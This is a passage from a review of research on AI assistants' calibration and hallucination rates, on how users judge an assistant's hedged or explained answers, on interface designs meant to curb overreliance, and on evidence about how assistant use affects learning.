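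That is a modest improvement, and on unfamiliar tasks stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. Training a second large model to predict whether the first model's answers were right worked nearly as well (errors of 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on new ones), but it required running both models. The model may also have learned some cues specific to its training questions, such as a missing paragraph.

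### How well current models do

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The benchmark measures factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and how often models decline to answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to k = 1. A separate "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, partially or not at all.

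In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version current in December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right answers and a net score (right minus wrong) of 67. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. A low hallucination rate is impressive only in a model that also gets many questions right, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest rates, 4% at certain settings, but the next lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

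A company can reduce this kind of guessing quickly. In *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis reported that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's best model fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while the share of right answers rose by four points. The hallucination rate rose in Anthropic's models at about the same time. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5 got 65.4% of questions right and answered wrongly on 63.6% of the rest, or about 22.0% of all questions. Its successor, Fable 5.1, got 67.2% right and answered wrongly on 72.6% of the rest, or about 23.8% of all questions. The table shows how the two Claude models would score under different penalties.

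| Penalty for a wrong answer | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| 1 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

An ordinary accuracy test would rank the newer model higher, while Artificial Analysis' own rule scores the two equally. With a penalty of 3, the older model would score higher, but both would do worse than a model that declined every question. Neither model was told to expect a penalty of 3, and they might have declined more often if they had been. This is Kalai and colleagues' reason for stating the threshold in the question.

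These tests count only whether a model answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to state a probability with each answer to 200 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered physical puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Answers were scored with the squared penalty, so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

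ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions. If it had stated 82.7% every time, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, so its ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones improved the score by about 0.04. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105. Stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, so knowing which answers to doubt was worth about 0.10 to the volunteer. One person on one test is thin evidence, and the unknowable questions were probably easy to spot. Still, the comparison suggests that the best models reached a human score by knowing more and not by being better judges of what they knew.

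Companies have since released newer models, which may perform differently. The more lasting limitation is that the researchers had to ask for the probabilities. People who use an assistant for a recipe or a contract rarely ask for them, so they have to judge its confidence from its wording.

### What readers take from the wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal probabilities that their answers were right with the estimates of people who read those answers and the models' usual explanations. Readers' estimates were much further from the models' actual accuracy for every model and type of question. On multiple-choice questions, the models were somewhat overconfident, and readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The models had useful information about their own reliability that their usual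 explanations didn't convey.

In the same study, longer explanations made readers more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. This is a problem for designers because a reader may take a thorough explanation as evidence that the answer is right, but a model can explain a wrong answer at any length. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, expressing doubt where that confidence was low, readers estimated the answers' accuracy more closely and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

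How an assistant words its doubt may also matter. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did better because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

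This is decent evidence that a first-person hedge can reduce overreliance. It is weaker evidence that "I" works better than "it", since one result can be significant and the other not even when the difference between them could be due to chance. If the difference is real, one plausible reason is that "it's not clear" can mean that doctors disagree, while "I'm not sure" can only mean that this answer may be wrong.

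Ordinary words for doubt are also vague. For *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two researchers sorted models' replies into hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally") and assertive ("definitely"). Their agreement was at first only 0.498, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It rose to 1.0 after they reread their written definitions, which ordinary users don't have. Those definitions also put plain statements in the same class as "likely". Many readers would surely take "The team plays in yellow" as more confident than that, so a study's count of how often models sound too sure depends partly on how it classifies sentences with no confidence marker.

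Percentages are more exact, but as Kalai and colleagues point out, they can produce awkward sentences, such as a claim to be 1/365 certain of a birthday. They suggest that a model can also signal doubt by asking a question or by leaving out details it isn't sure of. For example, it is better to answer "sometime in autumn" than to invent a date.

### Doubt that users can act on

Many products already display a warning that the assistant can make mistakes. People soon stop reading a warning that never changes, and those who take it seriously may start to doubt good answers as well as bad ones. Raters who mark down hedges may have these problems in mind, and their concern is reasonable.

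Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and its user could have got 50 right alone. A warning on every answer doesn't tell her which 20 are wrong. If she ignores the warnings, she ends up with 80 right answers, and if they lead her to stop using the assistant, she ends up with 50.

Now suppose the assistant expresses doubt about only 25 answers, of which 15 are wrong. The doubtful answers are right 40% of the time and the others 93% of the time (70 out of 75). If she follows the confident answers and uses her own judgement on the doubtful ones, getting half of them right, she gets 82 or 83 right in total. If she looks up all 25 and finds the correct answers, she gets 95. Selective doubt therefore helps only a little if it just makes people wary, and much more if it leads them to check the doubtful answers. They can do that only if the reply makes clear what is in doubt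 and how to settle it.

The invented answer about *Bend It Like Beckham*, which put the Hounslow Harriers in yellow and black, shows the difference. A blanket hedge would put "I may be mistaken, but" in front of the whole answer, which casts the same doubt on the correct name as on the invented colors. A better reply would be:

> The team is called the Hounslow Harriers. I don't know what color their uniform is. Written descriptions of the film rarely mention it, so any color I gave you would be a guess. A photo from one of the match scenes would show it.

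The reader now knows that she can use the name and has to look up the color. The reply also gives her a reason for the doubt that she can judge for herself and a check that takes a few seconds. It leaves out "yellow" because people in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments hardly ever declined to answer once they could see an answer on the screen. Someone who wants a guess for a pub quiz can ask for one, and the assistant can label it as a guess.

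All this depends on the assistant expressing doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong. In the example with 100 answers, five of the 75 confident ones are still wrong. A user who has learned that the assistant flags its weak answers has good reason to stop checking the rest, so those five errors become harder to catch as the hedges become more reliable. This hardly matters for a film quiz, but a user asking about a dose of medicine needs a way to check the confident answers too.

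## Helping users check an answer

In most experiments, showing people the reasons for answers has made them accept more answers, whether right or wrong, even though it seems the obvious way to help them check an answer and reject it when the reasons are bad.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people replies from a fictional assistant called Theta. Each person answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta was right on half of the questions. Some replies gave only the answer, while others added an explanation, three links to sources, or both. The explanations were the supporting details that assistants normally give, which may have little to do with how the model arrived at its answer.

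The last two columns of this table are calculated from the acceptance rates. The last column also assumes that people would accept answers at the same rates from an assistant that is right 90% of the time.

| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People's score | Score if the assistant were 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
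| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When answers came without explanations, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People rated the explained answers as equally well justified whether they were right or wrong (about 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7), and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from around 70% to 28%.

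With sources alone, people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources brought back much of the overreliance, but it also led people to accept more right answers. Sources alone therefore work better if the assistant is right less than about 57% of the time, and sources with an explanation work better above that. Current assistants are right well over 57% of the time on most everyday questions, which is a reason to keep the explanation and add sources to it.

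The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had links and ignored them. Those who opened links may just have been more careful. More worryingly, they still got most of these questions wrong, although Kim and colleagues had found the linked pages relevant and generally accurate. One likely reason is that readers still had to search a whole page for the sentence that mattered.

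Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradiction and 83.3% of those with a consistent explanation. So contradictions seem to help people reject wrong answers, though the evidence comes from only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. None of the right answers came with a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions.

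### When checking is worth the effort

Some checks take only a few seconds, such as comparing 213 with 430. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They argue that most explanations fail to reduce overreliance because reading them critically is about as much work as doing the task.

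In a simplified version of this idea, p is the chance that an answer is wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and v is the cost of checking. If a check always catches the error in time, checking pays when

v < pL.

Suppose an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and each error wastes an hour of the user's work. Checking an answer is then worth at most three minutes of the user's time. Users won't check an explanation that takes ten minutes to work through, but its presence may still reassure them.

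Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to solve mazes. A simulated AI suggested an exit and, for some people, highlighted the path to it. When the exit was wrong, the path ran through a wall. The highlighted path had no detectable effect on overreliance in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares. In 50 × 50 mazes, it helped people reject wrong exits and raised their overall accuracy, because following a line is much easier than solving a maze of that size. People accepted more wrong exits when the AI gave the path as written directions ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it. They accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them more money.

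The same account fits many older experiments. Fok and Weld list 29 tasks on which researchers had tested AI explanations. In five of them, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation mostly showed what had influenced the AI, for example by highlighting the words that led it to label a review as fake. People working with the AI beat both in only three of those tasks, and in those three they also did so without the explanation. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known, so the split looks cleaner than it would if they had predicted it in advance.

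A quick check can also show that an answer is wrong without showing what the right one is. If an assistant's suggested route through a maze crosses a wall, the user can see that the route fails but may still have to find another. Many questions people ask assistants, such as whether to take a job, have no answer that can be traced like a route.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, tested displays that broke AI advice down in more detail or added explanations in ordinary language. These displays changed how often people followed correct advice but had no detectable effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. Across the experiment, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI's advice was correct in about two thirds of those cases.

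Some designers have tried showing only part of an explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies of this, one with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. People were better at rejecting wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations helped more. That fits the maze results, since hiding part of an explanation that people can check makes it harder to check.

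### Making people think first

People can ignore even an easy check. Medicine and aviation address this with built-in pauses, such as checklists or a "diagnostic time-out" in which doctors reconsider a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied these pauses, called cognitive forcing functions, to AI advice.

The 199 participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of them also saw how confident it was. Others answered first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

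| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions clearly helped people reject wrong advice, but when the AI was wrong, those people still did far worse than people who had never seen it. Overall scores hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that when its advice was right, people answered correctly about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and about 67% of the time with a forcing function. This estimate is rough because the published averages are adjusted, but it suggests that people lost most of the gain because they also became less willing to take good advice. Following the AI every time would have produced the right ingredient on 75%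 of the questions.

Each of the three forcing functions has its own weakness, but Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them, so their experiment doesn't show which is best.

#### Answering first

Someone who has already committed to an answer notices when the assistant disagrees, but still has to work out who is right. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had all 400 participants answer before seeing advice from GPT-4o. The tasks were logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimates of how many beans were in a jar. The advice was either left unchanged or given one of three changes: a disclaimer telling people to verify it, highlighting on the words the model was least sure of, or a rewrite that guided people towards the answer without stating it.

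The changes reduced overreliance, but they generally also made people follow less of the good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Each person saw just two logic questions, too few for anyone to get used to the disclaimer and stop reading it. The rewritten advice made people better at sticking with their own correct answers, but it took them significantly longer to read.

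Everyone in this experiment answered first, so it can't show how much that step helps with a language model. Even with the step, plenty of overreliance remained for other features to reduce.

#### Waiting

A delay works only if people use it to think about the problem, and they can look at their phones instead. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) considered long delays for a chatbot but dropped them because they could feel like a punishment in a quick exchange. They tested six other obstacles with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One made people draft their own reply before the model answered, and another blurred the answer unless they held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together.

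All six obstacles made the work slower and harder, and made people feel that the writing was more their own. Chen and Gero found that an obstacle could help when the effort went into the writing but get in the way when it went into the interface, which counts against the four keys. They didn't measure whether people caught more errors, so only the meal experiment still supports the 30-second wait as a way to help people reject wrong advice.

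#### Asking for advice

Showing advice only on request made sense for the meal task, where an AI suggestion would otherwise have been shown every time. People who open a chatbot have already chosen to ask, and in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, having to ask gave people little protection. Showing advice only on request may be more useful for AI output that otherwise appears unprompted, such as search summaries and suggested text in an email.

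#### Who benefits, and who puts up with it

Buçinca and colleagues report that, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This finding is a correlation between ratings and scores. People rated forcing functions as more complex than suggestions shown immediately, but they didn't like them significantly less (an average of 3.62 versus 3.78 out of 5).

The dislike came mainly from people with a high "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking, who also seemed to benefit most. When the AI was wrong, they chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement 2% of the time without forcing functions and 11% of the time with them. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues worry that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups. But on the simpler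 question of which ingredient to remove, the two groups had similar gains of 21 and 17 points, so the evidence for a widening gap is fairly weak.

A company also has to consider whether people will keep using the product. Riva, interviewed in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM), expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate such obstacles more readily than consumers, who "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands".

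Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest using forcing functions only where they are likely to change the outcome. The assistant from the previous section expresses doubt about 25 of its 100 answers, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. A 30-second pause on every answer would add 50 minutes. Pausing only on the doubtful answers would take 12 and a half minutes and still cover three quarters of the errors.

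### Critiques beside the answer

A pause gives people time to find a flaw, and a critique can point them to one. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) argues that AI should act as a "provocateur" that criticizes a person's report and leaves the writing to them. In a milder version, the assistant does the work but also criticizes its own suggestions.

*It makes you think* (2025) describes a system of this kind for drawing up shortlists. It suggested factors for judging the candidates and added "provocations", which were short critiques of those suggestions and alternatives to them. The 24 participants showed many signs of critical thinking in how they described their work. The study left measuring the effect to later research, so it can't show whether people rejected more bad suggestions or just felt more thoughtful.

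Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, measured errors. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing and the draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted mistake, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan. A second group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

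People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest mistakes, and those who asked "what if" missed the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no exercise. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the result was the opposite, and the assumptions exercise made accurate feedback less likely than no exercise. The adjusted analysis also reverses which tasks were harder, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards. Until they explain the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence that either exercise helps people reject wrong output. It found no significant effect on how often people wrongly rejected good drafts.

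Participants rated the two exercises together as the most helpful, even though combining them did not significantly reduce missed mistakes.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard assistant with three versions of a system called Deep3. One had users explain its answer in their own words, one presented counterarguments and common misconceptions, and one gave hints. The 85 participants, mostly students, used their assistant to learn a concept and solve a coin-weighing puzzle.

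After the concept task, people with the standard assistant rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored only 1.90 out of 3 on a graded question. People who had to explain the answer back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, and scored 2.36, but the gain in score was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The counterarguments produced no significant gain on either task, and people answered, on average, fewer than one of the two or three counterargument questions they saw in each task. Only the hints clearly beat the standard assistant, and only on the puzzle. That gain can't be attributed to the hints alone, because the Deep3 versions also gave shorter replies and offered summaries and quizzes.

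Deep3 tested what people understood immediately after using it, not whether they could spot a wrong answer. People can understand an explanation without knowing that it is false, so the test can't show that explaining back or reading counterarguments improves either kind of reliance.

The evidence is better for phrasing the explanation itself as a question. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite work by Danry and colleagues in which this made people better at spotting flawed reasoning. *Is That Clear?* (2026) distinguishes such questions from the clarifying questions many assistants now ask before they answer, to find out what the user wants. A question like "Does 213 million out of 430 million come to two thirds?" gives the reader something to test, unlike "Would you like a short or a detailed answer?"

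### An example screen

One question Kim and colleagues used early in their research was whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. The screen below shows an answer to a similar question from a tenant in Westmark. The state, the law and the quotation are all invented.

> Yes, you can collect rainwater from your roof in Westmark if you store no more than 100 gallons and use it outdoors.
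>
> Westmark Water Code, section 12: "A household may store up to 100 gallons of roof water for outdoor use." (The link opens the code at this sentence.)
>
> The code doesn't say whether tenants need their landlord's permission. If you rent, you can check your lease for a clause on alterations, or ask before you attach a barrel to the drainpipe.

The tenant can compare the answer with the quoted sentence in about ten seconds, without leaving the screen. This matters because most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link. The link is still useful for checking whether the next sentence of the code contains an exception. The software should copy the quotation from the page and confirm that it appears there, because a model can invent a quotation, and a false one would make a wrong answer more convincing.

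The screen leaves out the history of water rights and the reasons for the limit. These details would make the reply look more thorough without helping the tenant check it. The doubt is about the one part of her situation that the quoted rule doesn't cover, and she can settle it by reading her lease.

The screen doesn't make her guess first or wait, because a mistake about a rain barrel is usually easy to fix. A designer could justify an extra step for a dose of children's medicine. The assistant could ask the parent to type in the child's weight and the strength printed on the bottle, then show the calculation next to the dosing table from the official leaflet. Typing in the strength takes a few seconds and makes the parent look at the bottle, which would reveal a mix-up between two strengths.

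Nobody has tested this exact screen. A fair test would include wrong answers, such as a first line of "200 gallons" that the quotation just below it contradicts. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the contradiction would lead more people to reject the answer, but most people in their experiment accepted the wrong answer even when the explanation contradicted it. A designer could therefore have the software compare the two numbers and hold back the reply when they don't match.

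## What ordinary assistants do to users' skills

Quick checks help users catch wrong answers, but a student who copies right answers still loses practice. In several trials, people who had used an ordinary assistant, one that answers whatever they ask, did worse on a later test without it than people who had worked alone. In one closely supervised trial, the people who had used the assistant did better.

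### Practising with the answers to hand

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, which progressed from the level of 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step problems. About half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it the solutions, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right result at once. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants earned the same amount however they answered, and they could skip any problem.

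The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and added a short pretest. The third used reading practice questions for the SAT, an American college admission test. Its 201 participants answered five questions with or without GPT-5 and then three more without it. The table shows how people did on the final three questions. The last column is the share solved divided by the share attempted.

| | Solved | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
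|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, after practice with AI | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| Fractions, after practice alone | 74% | 11% | 83% |
| Fractions with pretest, after practice with AI | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| Fractions with pretest, after practice alone | 77% | 7% | 83% |
| Reading, after practice with AI | 76% | 8% | 83% |
| Reading, after practice alone | 89% | 1% | 90% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to keep only those who could do basic fractions. But anyone with GPT-5 could solve three without knowing any fractions. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the people who practised alone and only 3% of those with the assistant. If everyone removed had solved none of the last three problems, the two groups would have tied at about 55%.

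The second experiment used the pretest to exclude participants, which removed about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The gap shrank to six points but was still statistically significant (p = 0.019). For fractions, this six-point gap after 15 minutes is the better estimate.

Liu and colleagues interpret the skipped problems as a loss of persistence. They suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do. The difference in skipping was significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second. Skipping is also an imperfect measure of persistence, since someone who hasn't practised three-step fractions may skip one because she can't do it.

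The reading experiment better supports the persistence explanation. Adults who worked alone can't have gained much reading skill from five practice questions, so their 13-point lead more likely means that people who had just lost the assistant tried less hard. That drop in effort might wear off within the hour. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so their results can't show how long it lasts.

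*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied a task closer to ordinary work. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, including a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half had an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

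Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. Those with the assistant took about two minutes less on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they all finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

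The gap was widest on quiz questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without the assistant had run into more errors, including some in their use of Trio, and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this is why those programmers learned more, which fits Bjork and Bjork's idea of desirable difficulties. The trial was small and the quiz came straight after the task, so it is good evidence of an immediate loss but doesn't show whether the loss lasts.

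### A trial in which students learned more

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Some students could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open on their screen. The others could use only ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia, and supervisors in the room checked that they complied. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, again without help. They had not known that more tests were coming.

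Students with access to AI got about 63.5% of the first test right, compared with 56.3% for students without it, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. On a second test a week later, the scores were about 53.9% and 50.0%, a gain of 0.21 standard deviations. These gains amounted to about a third of a question on the first test and two fifths of a question on the second. The students who had used AI a week earlier also wrote slightly better essays without it.

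These averages include the third of students who had access to ChatGPT but never opened it, so the gain among those who used it was probably larger. But students in the AI group more often broke the rules during the first test, and excluding everyone who admitted to this cuts the immediate gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the later result doesn't have this problem, but it is less certain (p = 0.068), with a plausible range from about zero to 0.44 standard deviations. The trial is therefore strong evidence that ChatGPT did these students no serious harm, and decent evidence that it helped a little.

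Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many experiments in this literature test systems designed for teaching, so that average is weak evidence about ordinary assistants. Some experiments with ordinary assistants found no effect on learning. In a trial of 117 people that Fan describes, ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what they knew afterwards.

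Students without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the gain that Contractor and Reyes measured.

### Why the trials disagree

Contractor and Reyes held study time nearly constant. Students couldn't leave early, whereas at home they could stop once they finished. Both groups spent about 33 of the 35 minutes on the task, and the students with AI moved about 5% of their time from writing to reading and searching.

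*Faster Completion, Less Learning* shows how much time students save with chatbots. Rismanchian and colleagues, some of whom work for the publisher McGraw Hill, analyzed ten years of records from its online mathematics platform ALEKS, covering 3.2 million attempts to learn a topic. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things around on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students. It did not detectably change among fifth graders.

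Faster work could also mean that students had got better at word problems. Rismanchian and colleagues tested this with records from an exam that colleges use to place students in mathematics courses. Students who took the exam unsupervised became faster at word problems after ChatGPT's release, but supervised students did not. Improved skill should have made both groups faster, so AI use is the most likely reason for the change.

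A rough calculation shows how AI could help students learn more per hour and still leave them knowing less. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the session raised the scores of students without AI by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI added another 0.28, so students with AI learned about 27% more in the same time. If they had also cut their time by 27%, as college students did on word problems, they would have learned

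1.27 × 0.73 ≈ 0.93

times as much as students without AI, a loss of 7%. The calculation assumes that learning is proportional to time and that AI helps as much with algebra as with gene editing, and neither is likely to be exactly true. More generally, a student who saves a share s of the study time has to learn faster by more than s/(1 − s) to come out ahead. For someone who saves half the time, that means learning twice as fast.

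The programmers spent about 23 minutes on the task with the assistant and 25 without it, so time on the task doesn't explain their loss. Their instructions may explain some of it. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat $150. Contractor and Reyes told students to study as they would for a college assignment, and each correct test answer earned a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, there was no reward for right answers and no penalty for wrong ones.

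The tasks also differed in what the assistant could take over. With fractions and Trio, it could do what people later had to do alone. At Middlebury, it could write the essay, but the test covered facts and ideas that students learned mainly by reading, and handing over some of the writing left them more time to read.

People also asked for different things. In ChatGPT's logs, 56% of the students with access asked it to explain a concept and 29% asked it to draft text. Of the people who had GPT-5 in the second fractions experiment, 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers. But asking for explanations doesn't guarantee that a group learns more. Of the 25 programmers with the assistant for whom Shen and Tamkin had usable recordings, 21 asked it to explain something at least once, yet as a group they learned less than the programmers who worked alone.

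What people ask for seems to matter. Contractor and Reyes list six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards using an AI tool as a study aid, for instance with written guidance. The steering raised later test scores in four of them. But the trials described here differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes. Study time is probably the most important difference for schools, because students are freest to cut it when doing homework.

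### Who asks for answers

Within each trial, people who used the assistant to understand the material tended to do better afterwards than people who used it to get the work done. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more capable or more interested to begin with. The trials therefore don't show that anyone can avoid the loss by asking better questions.

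Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the programmers with the assistant into six patterns.

| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
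| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 33% on the quiz, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers who had no assistant. The 86% figure comes from only two people. The slowest group also learned least, so spending longer with an assistant isn't enough to ensure learning.

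Anthropic says the analysis doesn't show that the patterns caused the scores. The bottom twelve seem to have lost nothing by using AI, but the group without the assistant was a mix of programmers, including some who would have had it write everything. If the bottom twelve were the more motivated half, they might have scored 80% without AI, in which case they lost something too.

The second fractions experiment allows a closer look at this problem because it had a pretest. The pretest scores in this table are the final scores minus the average changes that Liu and colleagues report.

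| | People | Pretest | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI mainly for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% |
| Had AI but said they didn't use it | 37 | 78% | 89% |
| Had no AI | 277 | 76% | 77% |

The 37 people who ignored the assistant had practised in nearly the same way as the 277 who never had one, yet they scored 12 points higher. The assistant can hardly have taught people who didn't use it, so these 37 were probably better at fractions or more determined. The pretest barely detected this, perhaps because it had only three easy problems. The four groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the groups started out alike, but the 12-point gap shows that people with similar pretest scores could still differ in ways that mattered later.

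How much asking for answers lowered people's scores therefore depends on what one assumes about everyone else. Because people were assigned at random, the group without AI should include the same mix of types, and it averaged 77%. If the assistant made no difference to people who ignored it or used it for hints, those who asked for answers would have scored about 75% on their own, and asking for answers lowered their scores by 10 points. If people who asked for hints were instead as capable as those who ignored the assistant, they would have scored 89% alone. In that case, using hints lowered their scores by 13 points, and asking for answers lowered the other group's scores by only 4 or 5.

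The first assumption is more plausible because people who asked for hints had the lowest pretest scores. But both assumptions fit the final results, and a designer would make opposite choices depending on which is true. The average loss of six points across the whole group doesn't depend on either assumption, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

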